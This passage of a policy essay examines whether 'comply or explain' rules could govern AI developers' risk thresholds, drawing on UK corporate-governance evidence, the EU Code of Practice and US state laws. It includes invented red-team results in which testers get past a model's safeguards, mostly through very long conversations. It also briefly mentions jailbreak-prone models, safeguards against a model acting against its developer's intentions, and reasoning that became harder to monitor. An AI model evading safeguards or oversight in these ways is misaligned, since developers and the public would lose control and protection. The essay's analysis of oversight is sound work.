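Average compliance with a provision rose from 76.7% in 1998 to 91.4% in 2004, and the share of companies that departed from at least one provision fell from over 90% to 44%. Compliance rose most on two provisions that asked for more than Cadbury's code had. One limited directors' notice periods to a year, where Cadbury had allowed three-year contracts, and compliance rose from 35% to 80%. The other called for a senior independent director, which Cadbury had not mentioned, and compliance rose from 57% to 92%. This is the best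 evidence that a default changes behaviour, although the study had no comparison group, and the collapses of Enron and WorldCom in 2001 and 2002 probably added to the pressure on boards.

The explanations were much less impressive. In 17% of the 1,576 departures, or about 270 cases, the company gave no reason, even though the code required one. The study sorted the other explanations by whether they contained specific, verifiable details of the company's circumstances. Roughly, out of every ten departures, two had no explanation, six had a general one and two had a specific one. The study didn't judge whether the specific reasons made business sense, so even two in ten may overstate the share of good explanations. The journal version, *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), also reports rising compliance and frequent use of standard explanations.

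A specific explanation gives shareholders reasons they can dispute, which a general one does not. In 1998 Rentokil Initial gave a general explanation for directors' contracts that exceeded the one-year limit, stating that they were in the company's best interests. In 2002 GlaxoSmithKline also departed from the limit, but it set out the notice each side had to give, described the clauses that restricted directors from joining competitors, and argued that a shorter contract would give its intellectual property less protection.

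Other European countries had similar trouble. A study for the European Commission, *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance*, examined 270 listed companies in 18 member states and surveyed investors, business associations and directors' institutes. The summary in *Europe* (2009) reports that regulators and institutional shareholders widely supported comply or explain, but that the information companies gave could clearly be improved. Most explanations were not informative enough. When the Commission later consulted on the subject, a large majority of respondents wanted better explanations from companies.

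### The recent British record

The FRC now samples 100 companies for its annual review. The number that reported at least one departure has varied widely.

| Review | Companies reporting a departure |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 73 |
| 2023 | 63 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 25 |
| 2026 | 39 |

The 2026 figure comes from the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) and is the first under a revised code. *Corporate Law Update* (2026), from the London law firm Macfarlanes, reports that the FRC considered the figure broadly in line with a long-term level of about a third, but the average of these five reviews is closer to half. The 14-point rise since 2025 is not very firm evidence of a change, because with samples of this size its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 27 points.

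A low number of reported departures isn't necessarily good news. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) states that several companies had reported full compliance when they had departed from a provision. Companies may also follow a provision that doesn't suit them just to avoid explaining themselves. The FRC (2026) acknowledged that investors, their advisers and companies themselves had come to regard departures with suspicion. Companies then declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve shareholders better, and fill their reports with boilerplate.

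Explanations still vary in quality. FM magazine's *UK FRC* reports that in 2023 the FRC again found unexplained departures and boilerplate explanations. By 2026 nearly all companies named the provisions they had departed from, but the FRC still thought their explanations could improve.

Even an explanation that the FRC presents as robust can leave a reader dissatisfied. The code recommends that outsiders help to review a board's performance at least every three years. One company explained that its external review had been due in 2021, that it had postponed the review because so many directors had changed, and that it had run internal reviews for 2022, 2023 and 2024 instead. It would decide during 2025 what to do next. The explanation is specific and checkable, and far better than most of the examples in the FRC's guidance. But four years after the external review was due, the company had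 still not promised to hold one. An AI developer could postpone a threshold for just as long, with a new and reasonable explanation each year.

### Whether investors took any notice

Comply or explain depends on someone reading the explanations and acting on them. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues tested this by comparing share returns across groups of companies. Companies that complied did not have significantly higher returns than those that didn't. But companies that either complied or gave specific explanations returned about 5% a year more than non-compliant companies that gave general explanations or none. Adjusting for company size and book-to-market ratio widened the gap to more than 12% a year.

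The researchers concluded that a poor explanation can be a sign of poor governance, and that investors were missing it. If many investors had been buying the good explainers and selling the bad ones, prices would have adjusted and most of the gap would have disappeared. I would be cautious about the size of the gap, because the data cover less than six years, including a stock-market crash, and the researchers did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well.

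The changes in companies' explanations over time are more convincing evidence. Most companies gave the same type of explanation every year until they switched to full compliance. If shareholders had been pressing for better reasons, some companies would probably have moved from a general explanation to a specific one before complying. In the whole sample, only one company stopped complying with a provision and gave a specific, verifiable reason for a departure that wasn't temporary.

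The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions, had no non-executive directors, and explained this badly or not at all. Shareholders apparently didn't mind until the company's performance fell. In 2004 it took over a rival, Safeway, and issued the first profit warning in its history, followed by three more. By July 2005 its shares had underperformed the index of Britain's largest companies by nearly 40%. Under pressure from shareholders, it appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September.

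Investors may have even less time for explanations now. *From principles to prosperity* points out that large index funds own shares in thousands of companies and have limited resources to engage with each one. If a company is criticised for departing from the code whatever its reasons, it has little incentive to depart or to explain itself well.

This suggests that AI developers would be strongly inclined to adopt a default number. That would help where developers now publish no number, but it weakens the claim that comply or explain doesn't force a bad number on anyone. A developer whose own evidence supported a cut-off of 1.5 might adopt the official 2.0 to avoid having to explain its choice. One remedy is to count a number stricter than the default as compliance.

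### When a default should become a rule

The British study also suggests how the record of explanations could help decide which provisions to make compulsory. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues reasoned that flexibility is useful when companies depart from a provision for specific reasons, and harmful when they give no reason. For each provision, they therefore divided the number of specific explanations by the number of departures with no explanation. The ratio was below one for three provisions, including the one that non-executives should make up at least a third of the board. The researchers thought little would be lost by making that provision compulsory, since 98% of companies already followed it. For the provision on the senior independent director, specific explanations far outnumbered missing ones, so there was more reason to keep the flexibility.

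Suppose that AI developers have published 40 model reports under a comply-or-explain rule, with these results for two provisions.

| Provision | Complied | Departed with a specific reason | Departed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| State how many times the test was run | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Set the uplift cut-off no higher than 2.0 | 26 | 12 | 2 |

The regulator could make the first provision binding straight away. It should read the twelve explanations about the second. If most of the developers had let their comparison groups use newer tools, it might write separate cut-offs for each type of comparison.

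A weakness of the method is that a developer could keep a provision soft by inventing specific reasons to depart from it. With only about a dozen developers, one company might account for several of the twelve explanations. Someone would therefore have to check the reasons before counting them.

### One entry, complying and departing

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 9 April 2014 on the quality of corporate governance* sets out what a company should include when it explains a departure from a recommendation in a corporate governance code. The company should state how and why it departed, and how it made the decision. If the departure is temporary, it should say when it expects to comply. If it took a different measure instead, it should describe the measure and explain how it serves the same purpose.

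An invented provision for AI developers could read as follows:

> Before testing, the developer sets an uplift cut-off of no more than 2.0. The developer does not release a model that scores above the cut-off unless testers get past its safeguards in no more than 1 attempt in 100.

The invented developer's first model scored 1.8. Its entry in the model report might be:

> The company complied. It set the cut-off at 2.0 on 3 March and began the trial on 17 March. The model scored 1.8, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 2.5. Although the score was below the cut-off, the company applied its safeguards because specialists could not rule the capability out. Testers got past the safeguards in 6 of 1,000 attempts.

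British companies that follow a provision usually need only say so. That would not be enough for an AI test, because readers told only "complied" would not learn that the interval extends well above 2.0. An interval that wide is realistic for two groups of thirty volunteers whose marks typically vary by about 20 points.

The developer's next model scores 2.2, and testers get past its safeguards in 20 of 1,000 attempts, twice the permitted rate. The developer decides to release the model and explains the departure using the Commission's elements.

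| Element | Entry in the model report |
|---|---|
| What it departed from | The limit on safeguards. The model scored 2.2, and testers succeeded in 20 of 1,000 attempts, against a limit of 10. |
| Why | Fourteen of the 20 successes used very long conversations. The company has a filter for these, but it also blocks one in five legitimate biology questions. |
| Who decided | The release committee, by five votes to two, on 12 May. The head of safety voted against. The board reviewed the decision on 14 May. |
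| Until when | 30 September. If testers still succeed in more than 10 of 1,000 attempts, the company will withdraw the model. |
| What replaces it | Only organisations that the company has vetted may use the model. It expects vetting to cut the number of misuse attempts by at least half, so no more should succeed than if the model had met the limit and gone on general release. |

Readers can test the claim in the last line. Twice the success rate on half the attempts gives the same number of successes, so the argument works if vetting does halve the attempts. An outsider might object that people inside vetted laboratories are more skilled, which would make each success more dangerous. A reader could also ask why the release couldn't wait until September, since the entry doesn't explain this.

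A boilerplate version would read:

> The company departed from the provision on safeguards. It considers its safeguards appropriate to the risks of the model and believes that release is in the best interests of its users. It keeps the matter under regular review.

A quick way to recognise boilerplate is to check whether the company could give the same explanation if the facts were very different. This explanation would have been just as suitable if testers had succeeded in 200 attempts.

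The FRC's own guidance has five criteria, which partly overlap with the Commission's. Under them, companies need not say who made the decision, but they should consider the risks of departing and describe what they are doing to reduce them, which an AI rule would certainly need. In the example, the developer should add its estimate of the danger that remains if vetting works less well than the developer expects.

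The same elements work for the other departures. A developer that changes a number could refer to its change log for the reason. One that withholds a number could have an outside body attest to it. British companies also worry about revealing their defences against hackers, and the FRC advises them not to disclose specific technical controls when reporting on cyber security.

### Who would read the explanations

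In Cadbury's model, shareholders read the explanations. They lose money if a board governs badly, and they can vote to replace it. An AI developer's shareholders, however, may profit from an early release, and they would suffer only a small part of the harm from an attack that killed thousands of people. The public would suffer most of it and has no vote in the company. In the Morrison case, shareholders acted only after things had gone wrong. With a biological weapon that would be too late, so someone has to read the explanation before the developer releases the model.

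Customers such as hospitals or government departments could refuse to buy from a developer that explains itself badly, and large buyers could write the standard into their contracts. But most victims of an attack would not be customers, and many customers would prefer a model with fewer safeguards because it refuses fewer of their questions.

Insurers have a better reason to read the explanations carefully, since they would pay part of any claim and could charge more for a weak explanation. But they have no financial stake in damage above the policy limit. If an attack did £10 billion of damage and the developer had £500 million of cover, the insurer would pay at most 5% of the cost. Insurers also set prices from records of past losses, and there are hardly any for this kind of disaster.

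Auditors are well placed to check facts, such as whether the developer set its cut-off on 3 March, whether it ran the trial only once and whether 20 attempts succeeded. These checks would be useful, since the FRC found undisclosed departures and the British study found some inaccurate explanations. But a biosecurity specialist should judge whether vetting is a good substitute for a better filter, and an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may hesitate to give a harsh answer.

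That leaves regulators, who can represent the public and see confidential material. The European Commission noted that few member states had public or specialised bodies to check companies' explanations, so we can't assume a regulator would be involved. But a regulator would have much less to review than an index fund does. If twelve developers each released six models a year, it would have 72 model reports to read. Outside specialists could make up for some of its lack of expertise, as Schuett and colleagues suggest.

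The regulator's powers would determine how binding the rule is. If it could only comment, as the FRC mostly does, a developer could publish a bad explanation and release the model anyway. If it could reject any explanation and stop the release, the default would in effect be a binding limit with exemptions. A middle option would be to let the regulator demand a fuller explanation and delay the release until the developer provides one. That would help reduce boilerplate, though it wouldn't stop a developer with a detailed but unconvincing case.

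The Commission also recommended that codes separate compulsory, comply-or-explain and voluntary provisions. An AI standard could do the same. Setting the cut-off before the test, counting every run and reporting the score could be compulsory, because it is hard to think of a good reason not to do them. The cut-off itself could be comply-or-explain while the evidence behind it remains weak.

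## What enacted laws require

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a developer to publish a numerical threshold. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all let developers choose their own thresholds, and differ mainly in how much detail they require and who checks it. The American rules are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the state's statute; New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act; and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. The EU's AI Act sets general duties, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet them.

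| | EU, for companies that signed the Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a threshold exist? | Yes, as risk tiers (Measure 4.1) | The developer must describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" (§22757.12(a)(2)) | As in California, but "in detail" (§1421(1)(b)) | As in California (Section 10(a)(2)) |
| Must it be numerical? | No, but it must be measurable | No | No | No |
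| Who sees it? | The regulator; the public may get a summary (Measure 10.2) | The public, apart from redactions (§22757.12(f)) | The public, apart from redactions (§1421(5)) | The public, apart from redactions; an auditor sees the full text (Section 10(d) and (g)) |
| Must the developer explain a departure? | It must explain changes (Measure 1.3), but may not release a model above its own limit | It must explain material changes and redactions; breaking its own framework is a violation (§22757.15) | As in California (§1421 and §1427) | As in California, and the auditor must explain material deviations (Section 10(d)(2)) |

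California's law already applies. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties in Illinois begin a year later.

### The European Code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It does not specify how much risk is acceptable, but the Code's Safety and Security chapter provides a procedure for deciding. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that have signed the chapter.

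Signatories must define tiers of risk before they decide whether to release a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities. A company is supposed to release a model only when every systemic risk is at a level it has defined as acceptable. The company sets that level itself, but it must do so in advance, so it can't simply adjust its tolerance to suit a model it wants to sell. It can still revise its framework, as long as it records how and why.

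A tier can be measurable without containing a number. For example, a tester could check whether a model "can design a workable DNA order that evades screening". It is less clear how loosely a company may interpret "measurable". xAI signed the chapter, but the framework it introduced in June 2026 contains no numerical limit, and Anthropic's lower biological threshold still depends on whether a model can "meaningfully help". Either company may have given the regulator something more exact.

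That regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Signatories must send it a Model Report with their analysis of systemic risks before they put a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only as far as this helps assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The invented developer could therefore give its cut-off and score to the AI Office alone.

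The Code also requires companies to justify the level of risk they accept. Martino Lena objects that it lets companies decide what counts as an adequate justification and how much to justify. The hypothetical developer could defend its figure of 2.0 by giving the full calculation, or by saying in one sentence that it consulted specialists.

### How far this is comply or explain

Companies don't have to sign the Code, and Meta declined. Under Article 55, a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". In paragraph 95 of its guidelines, the Commission expects such a company to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's. It adds that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the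 AI Office will know less about how the company works.

Suppose the invented developer does not sign the Code and relies on its panel of specialists instead of measurable tiers. In its gap analysis, the developer would describe the Code's tiers and the panel's procedure, then argue that the panel controls the risk equally well. It might point out that the panel grades the volunteers' plans without knowing which group wrote them, and records its verdict before anyone sets a release date.

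The European rule resembles comply or explain in that a developer may depart from the Code if it gives reasons, but the developer must also show that it meets the same legal duties in another way, and the Commission may disagree. A British listed company, by contrast, can explain why it has no senior independent director without putting anything in the director's place. The developer's explanation also goes to the Commission, so researchers and customers may never see it.

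If a signatory's model poses more risk than the company has defined as acceptable, the company must reduce the risk before releasing the model. Despite the phrase "comply or explain," it can't release the model anyway and publish an explanation. If it thinks the limit was wrong, it can change its framework, but it then has to defend the new limit.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Acting through the AI Office, it can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures under Articles 91 to 93. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No decision against a frontier developer seems to be public yet, so companies still have little guidance on what the Office will accept as measurable or adequate. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.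 Martino Lena thinks better access is necessary but not sufficient, because the Office would still be enforcing definitions the companies had written.

### What the American laws count as a catastrophe

The three state laws share most of their wording. They cover models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and place their main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies currently qualify. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that California's law would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update these definitions.

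All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This is only half of a risk threshold, because it quantifies the harm but not the probability, which only has to make the risk "foreseeable and material". The definition is also broader than the invented developer's own definition of the harm, which ignored attacks that kill 1,000 people or fewer.

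The definition partly determines which baseline a developer may use. It excludes information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't use this exclusion merely because a competitor's model already gives the same help. This removes one way that every company could excuse its own model by pointing to the others, an outcome that Koessler and colleagues feared.

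### How the four departures fare

The American laws require a large developer to publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including its thresholds, and to comply with it. The laws treat the four departures very differently.

A developer with no numerical threshold can comply easily. California and Illinois require it to describe how it "approaches" thresholds, and wording such as "significantly help" qualifies as one. Because the statutes refer to thresholds "used by" the developer, a developer may not need any. New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" the subject. A regulator there could argue that "significantly help", with no test or score attached, isn't detailed enough, but the statute doesn't define "in detail".

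Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers would then know that a number existed, but only if it was in the document before redaction. The invented developer wrote "significantly help" in its framework and kept its cut-off of 2.0 elsewhere, so it has no redaction to explain.

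A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore raise a numerical threshold after seeing a bad score, release the model the next day, and give its reasons four weeks later, without having to state which results it had seen. If the framework never included the threshold, the developer might not have to report the change at all.

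If crossing a threshold breaches a developer's framework, the developer has violated the law, however good its explanation. The statutes' exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to their ban on misleading claims, not to the duty to follow the framework. A developer that wants to depart lawfully from its standard must therefore change the standard first and then justify the change.

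Outsiders may not find out that a model has crossed a threshold. With each new model, a large developer has to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, these reports would cover whether a model had reached any stated risk thresholds, but the enacted text mentions only "the results of those assessments". Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which should at least make scores easier to compare. The public gets no assessments of models that a company uses internally. Late amendments to SB 53 removed these assessments from public disclosure, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and developers instead send confidential summaries to the state's emergency agency, normally every three months.

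The penalties are modest. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same figures for Illinois. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for the main duties to apply, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. The fine alone therefore gives a company little reason to keep numbers out of its framework, though the company may worry more about publicity or other lawsuits.

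### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by not applying safeguards that its own framework required at that level, which were meant to prevent the model from acting against its developer's intentions.

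OpenAI denied this and called the wording of its framework ambiguous. It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue long tasks unsupervised. It did not think this model had shown such autonomy. California's attorney general does not appear to have announced a finding.

OpenAI's framework set no threshold for long-range autonomy, so outsiders couldn't check this part of its answer. A published threshold would have helped, but it would not have resolved the disagreement over whether High cyber capability was enough to trigger the safeguards, because that depended on how OpenAI had worded the condition.

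The case also shows a drawback of penalising every breach. Under a comply-or-explain rule, OpenAI could have said it was releasing the model without those safeguards and explained why. Under SB 53, admitting that it had departed from its framework could have led to a fine, so the company had more reason to argue that the framework had never required the safeguards.

### Who checks

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), California's SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The law does protect whistleblowers who assess and manage catastrophic risks, the employees best placed to notice a breach.

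Illinois went further by becoming the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted framework and anything else reasonably needed for the audit, but the developer may require it to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no copies. The invented developer's auditor could therefore probably see the unpublished 2.0 and check whether the developer had set it before the trial.

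The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements, which include following the framework, and explain the reasons for it. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. This is the closest American law comes to a comply-or-explain rule, but the auditor writes the explanation, and it doesn't excuse the developer. If a developer broke its framework in January 2028 and the auditor reported at the end of the year, the public might not learn of the breach until early 2029. Because the audit tests whether a developer followed its own framework, one with a very lenient cut-off could pass.

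California has rules for AI auditors but does not require developers to use an auditor. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, which CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes as an attempt to stop companies from being the only judges of their own technology. One law creates a register of AI auditors, and the other lets the state accredit organisations that verify AI systems. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that a company can do business in California without an audit, though having one may reduce its legal liability. Auditors were to register from 2029, but Newsom soon ordered the state to bring some deadlines forward by about a year.

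### How detailed a framework should be

Verifying that a company follows its safety framework is of little use if the framework is too vague to violate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published on 10 November, describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and lets government bodies verify their claims. It lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will determine how California manages frontier AI risks for years.

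The invented developer could write its biological threshold at several levels of detail.

| What the framework contains | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Only the words "significantly help people with basic scientific training" | Almost nothing |
| The words, and a promise to run a planning trial | Whether the developer ran the trial |
| The trial's design, scoring rule and cut-off of 2.0 | Whether the model passed and the developer kept its word |
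| All of this, and the calculation behind the 2.0 | Whether the cut-off was reasonable |

The first of these probably satisfies California's wording. The Seoul commitments seem to require the third, since under them it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. New York may be the first to ask developers for their cut-offs. Its law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and may consider additional publication requirements if these would help safety and transparency. The office could plausibly ask developers to publish their cut-offs, or to submit them confidentially, without a new statute.

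### A list of judgements to disclose

Martino Lena proposes that the regulator, the AI Office, maintain a public list of the points in a model's life cycle at which a company has to make a value judgement, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. At each point, the company would state what it decided and on what principle. The Office would not prescribe the decision, but it could compare companies and ask one why its decisions consistently differed from the others'.

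She takes her examples from public documents. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released the model anyway because it regarded the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Each decision may have been defensible, but neither company had to present its decision as a choice and defend it.

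For thresholds, the list could include which comparison group the testers used, how they treated refusals and at what point they stopped trying to improve the model's performance. Current laws barely mention these choices. But like "apply and explain", the proposal sets no default, so comparing companies would help only if their answers were specific enough to differ.

### Minimum standards set by government

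The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the federal government to decide what an adequate framework is. Under its proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, each developer would still write its own framework, but would have to state thresholds for every major risk "in terms of model behavior or evaluation results", explain why its tests were sufficient, and include the conditions under which it would stop development or deployment. A threshold worded as "significantly help" would probably fail this standard, while a cut-off of 2.0 or a clear description of something the model can do would pass.

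Government examiners would check whether the developer followed its framework and, separately, whether the framework was good enough. Illinois's audits do not include the second check. Accredited private bodies might eventually help with the first check, but the government would always do the second itself.

Under the blueprint, the minimum standards could rise but never fall. This would prevent the quiet weakening that Stelling and colleagues found in two companies' frameworks, but it could also make it hard to correct a faulty test or a cut-off that proves too strict. The blueprint tries to allow for such corrections by letting regulators relax a technical standard as long as the public's margin of safety doesn't shrink. Relaxing a biological threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 would then require showing that the danger stays the same, and the evidence for that is as weak as the evidence for the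 original number.

California may move in a similar direction. On 18 November 2026, Newsom published expert recommendations that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that developers would also have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) describes the recommendations as a response to a gap in federal oversight. They are not yet law, and it is unclear from the published outline whether the baseline standards would contain numbers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the strictest state proposals have so far failed while more moderate ones became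 law, so a fixed numerical limit might be hard to pass.

### Criteria that governments keep to themselves

Americans for Responsible Innovation also claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The group's summary names no model, date or official, so the claim needs independent confirmation. It also fits poorly with the announcement of California's recommendations, which says the federal government leaves AI companies to police themselves. Both sources want stronger regulation, which gives them a reason to describe the present situation as unsatisfactory.

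*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, June 2026) discusses a proposed federal framework under which a government centre would have to evaluate models before release but could not block the release. Developers could go ahead if the centre missed a deadline. The Institute concluded that the requirement would be effective only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up.

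If officials are holding models back informally, the four questions apply to those officials too. A developer that doesn't know the government's threshold can't tell whether to retrain the model, improve its safeguards or challenge the decision. The public can't tell whether officials treat competitors equally or applied a safety standard at all. Governments have a better case than companies for keeping some details secret, because their tests may draw on classified information. That can justify withholding a test's contents, but it rarely justifies hiding that a standard exists or which risk it concerns.

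Under the blueprint's emergency power, officials would at least have to give reasons for halting a model. The order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.
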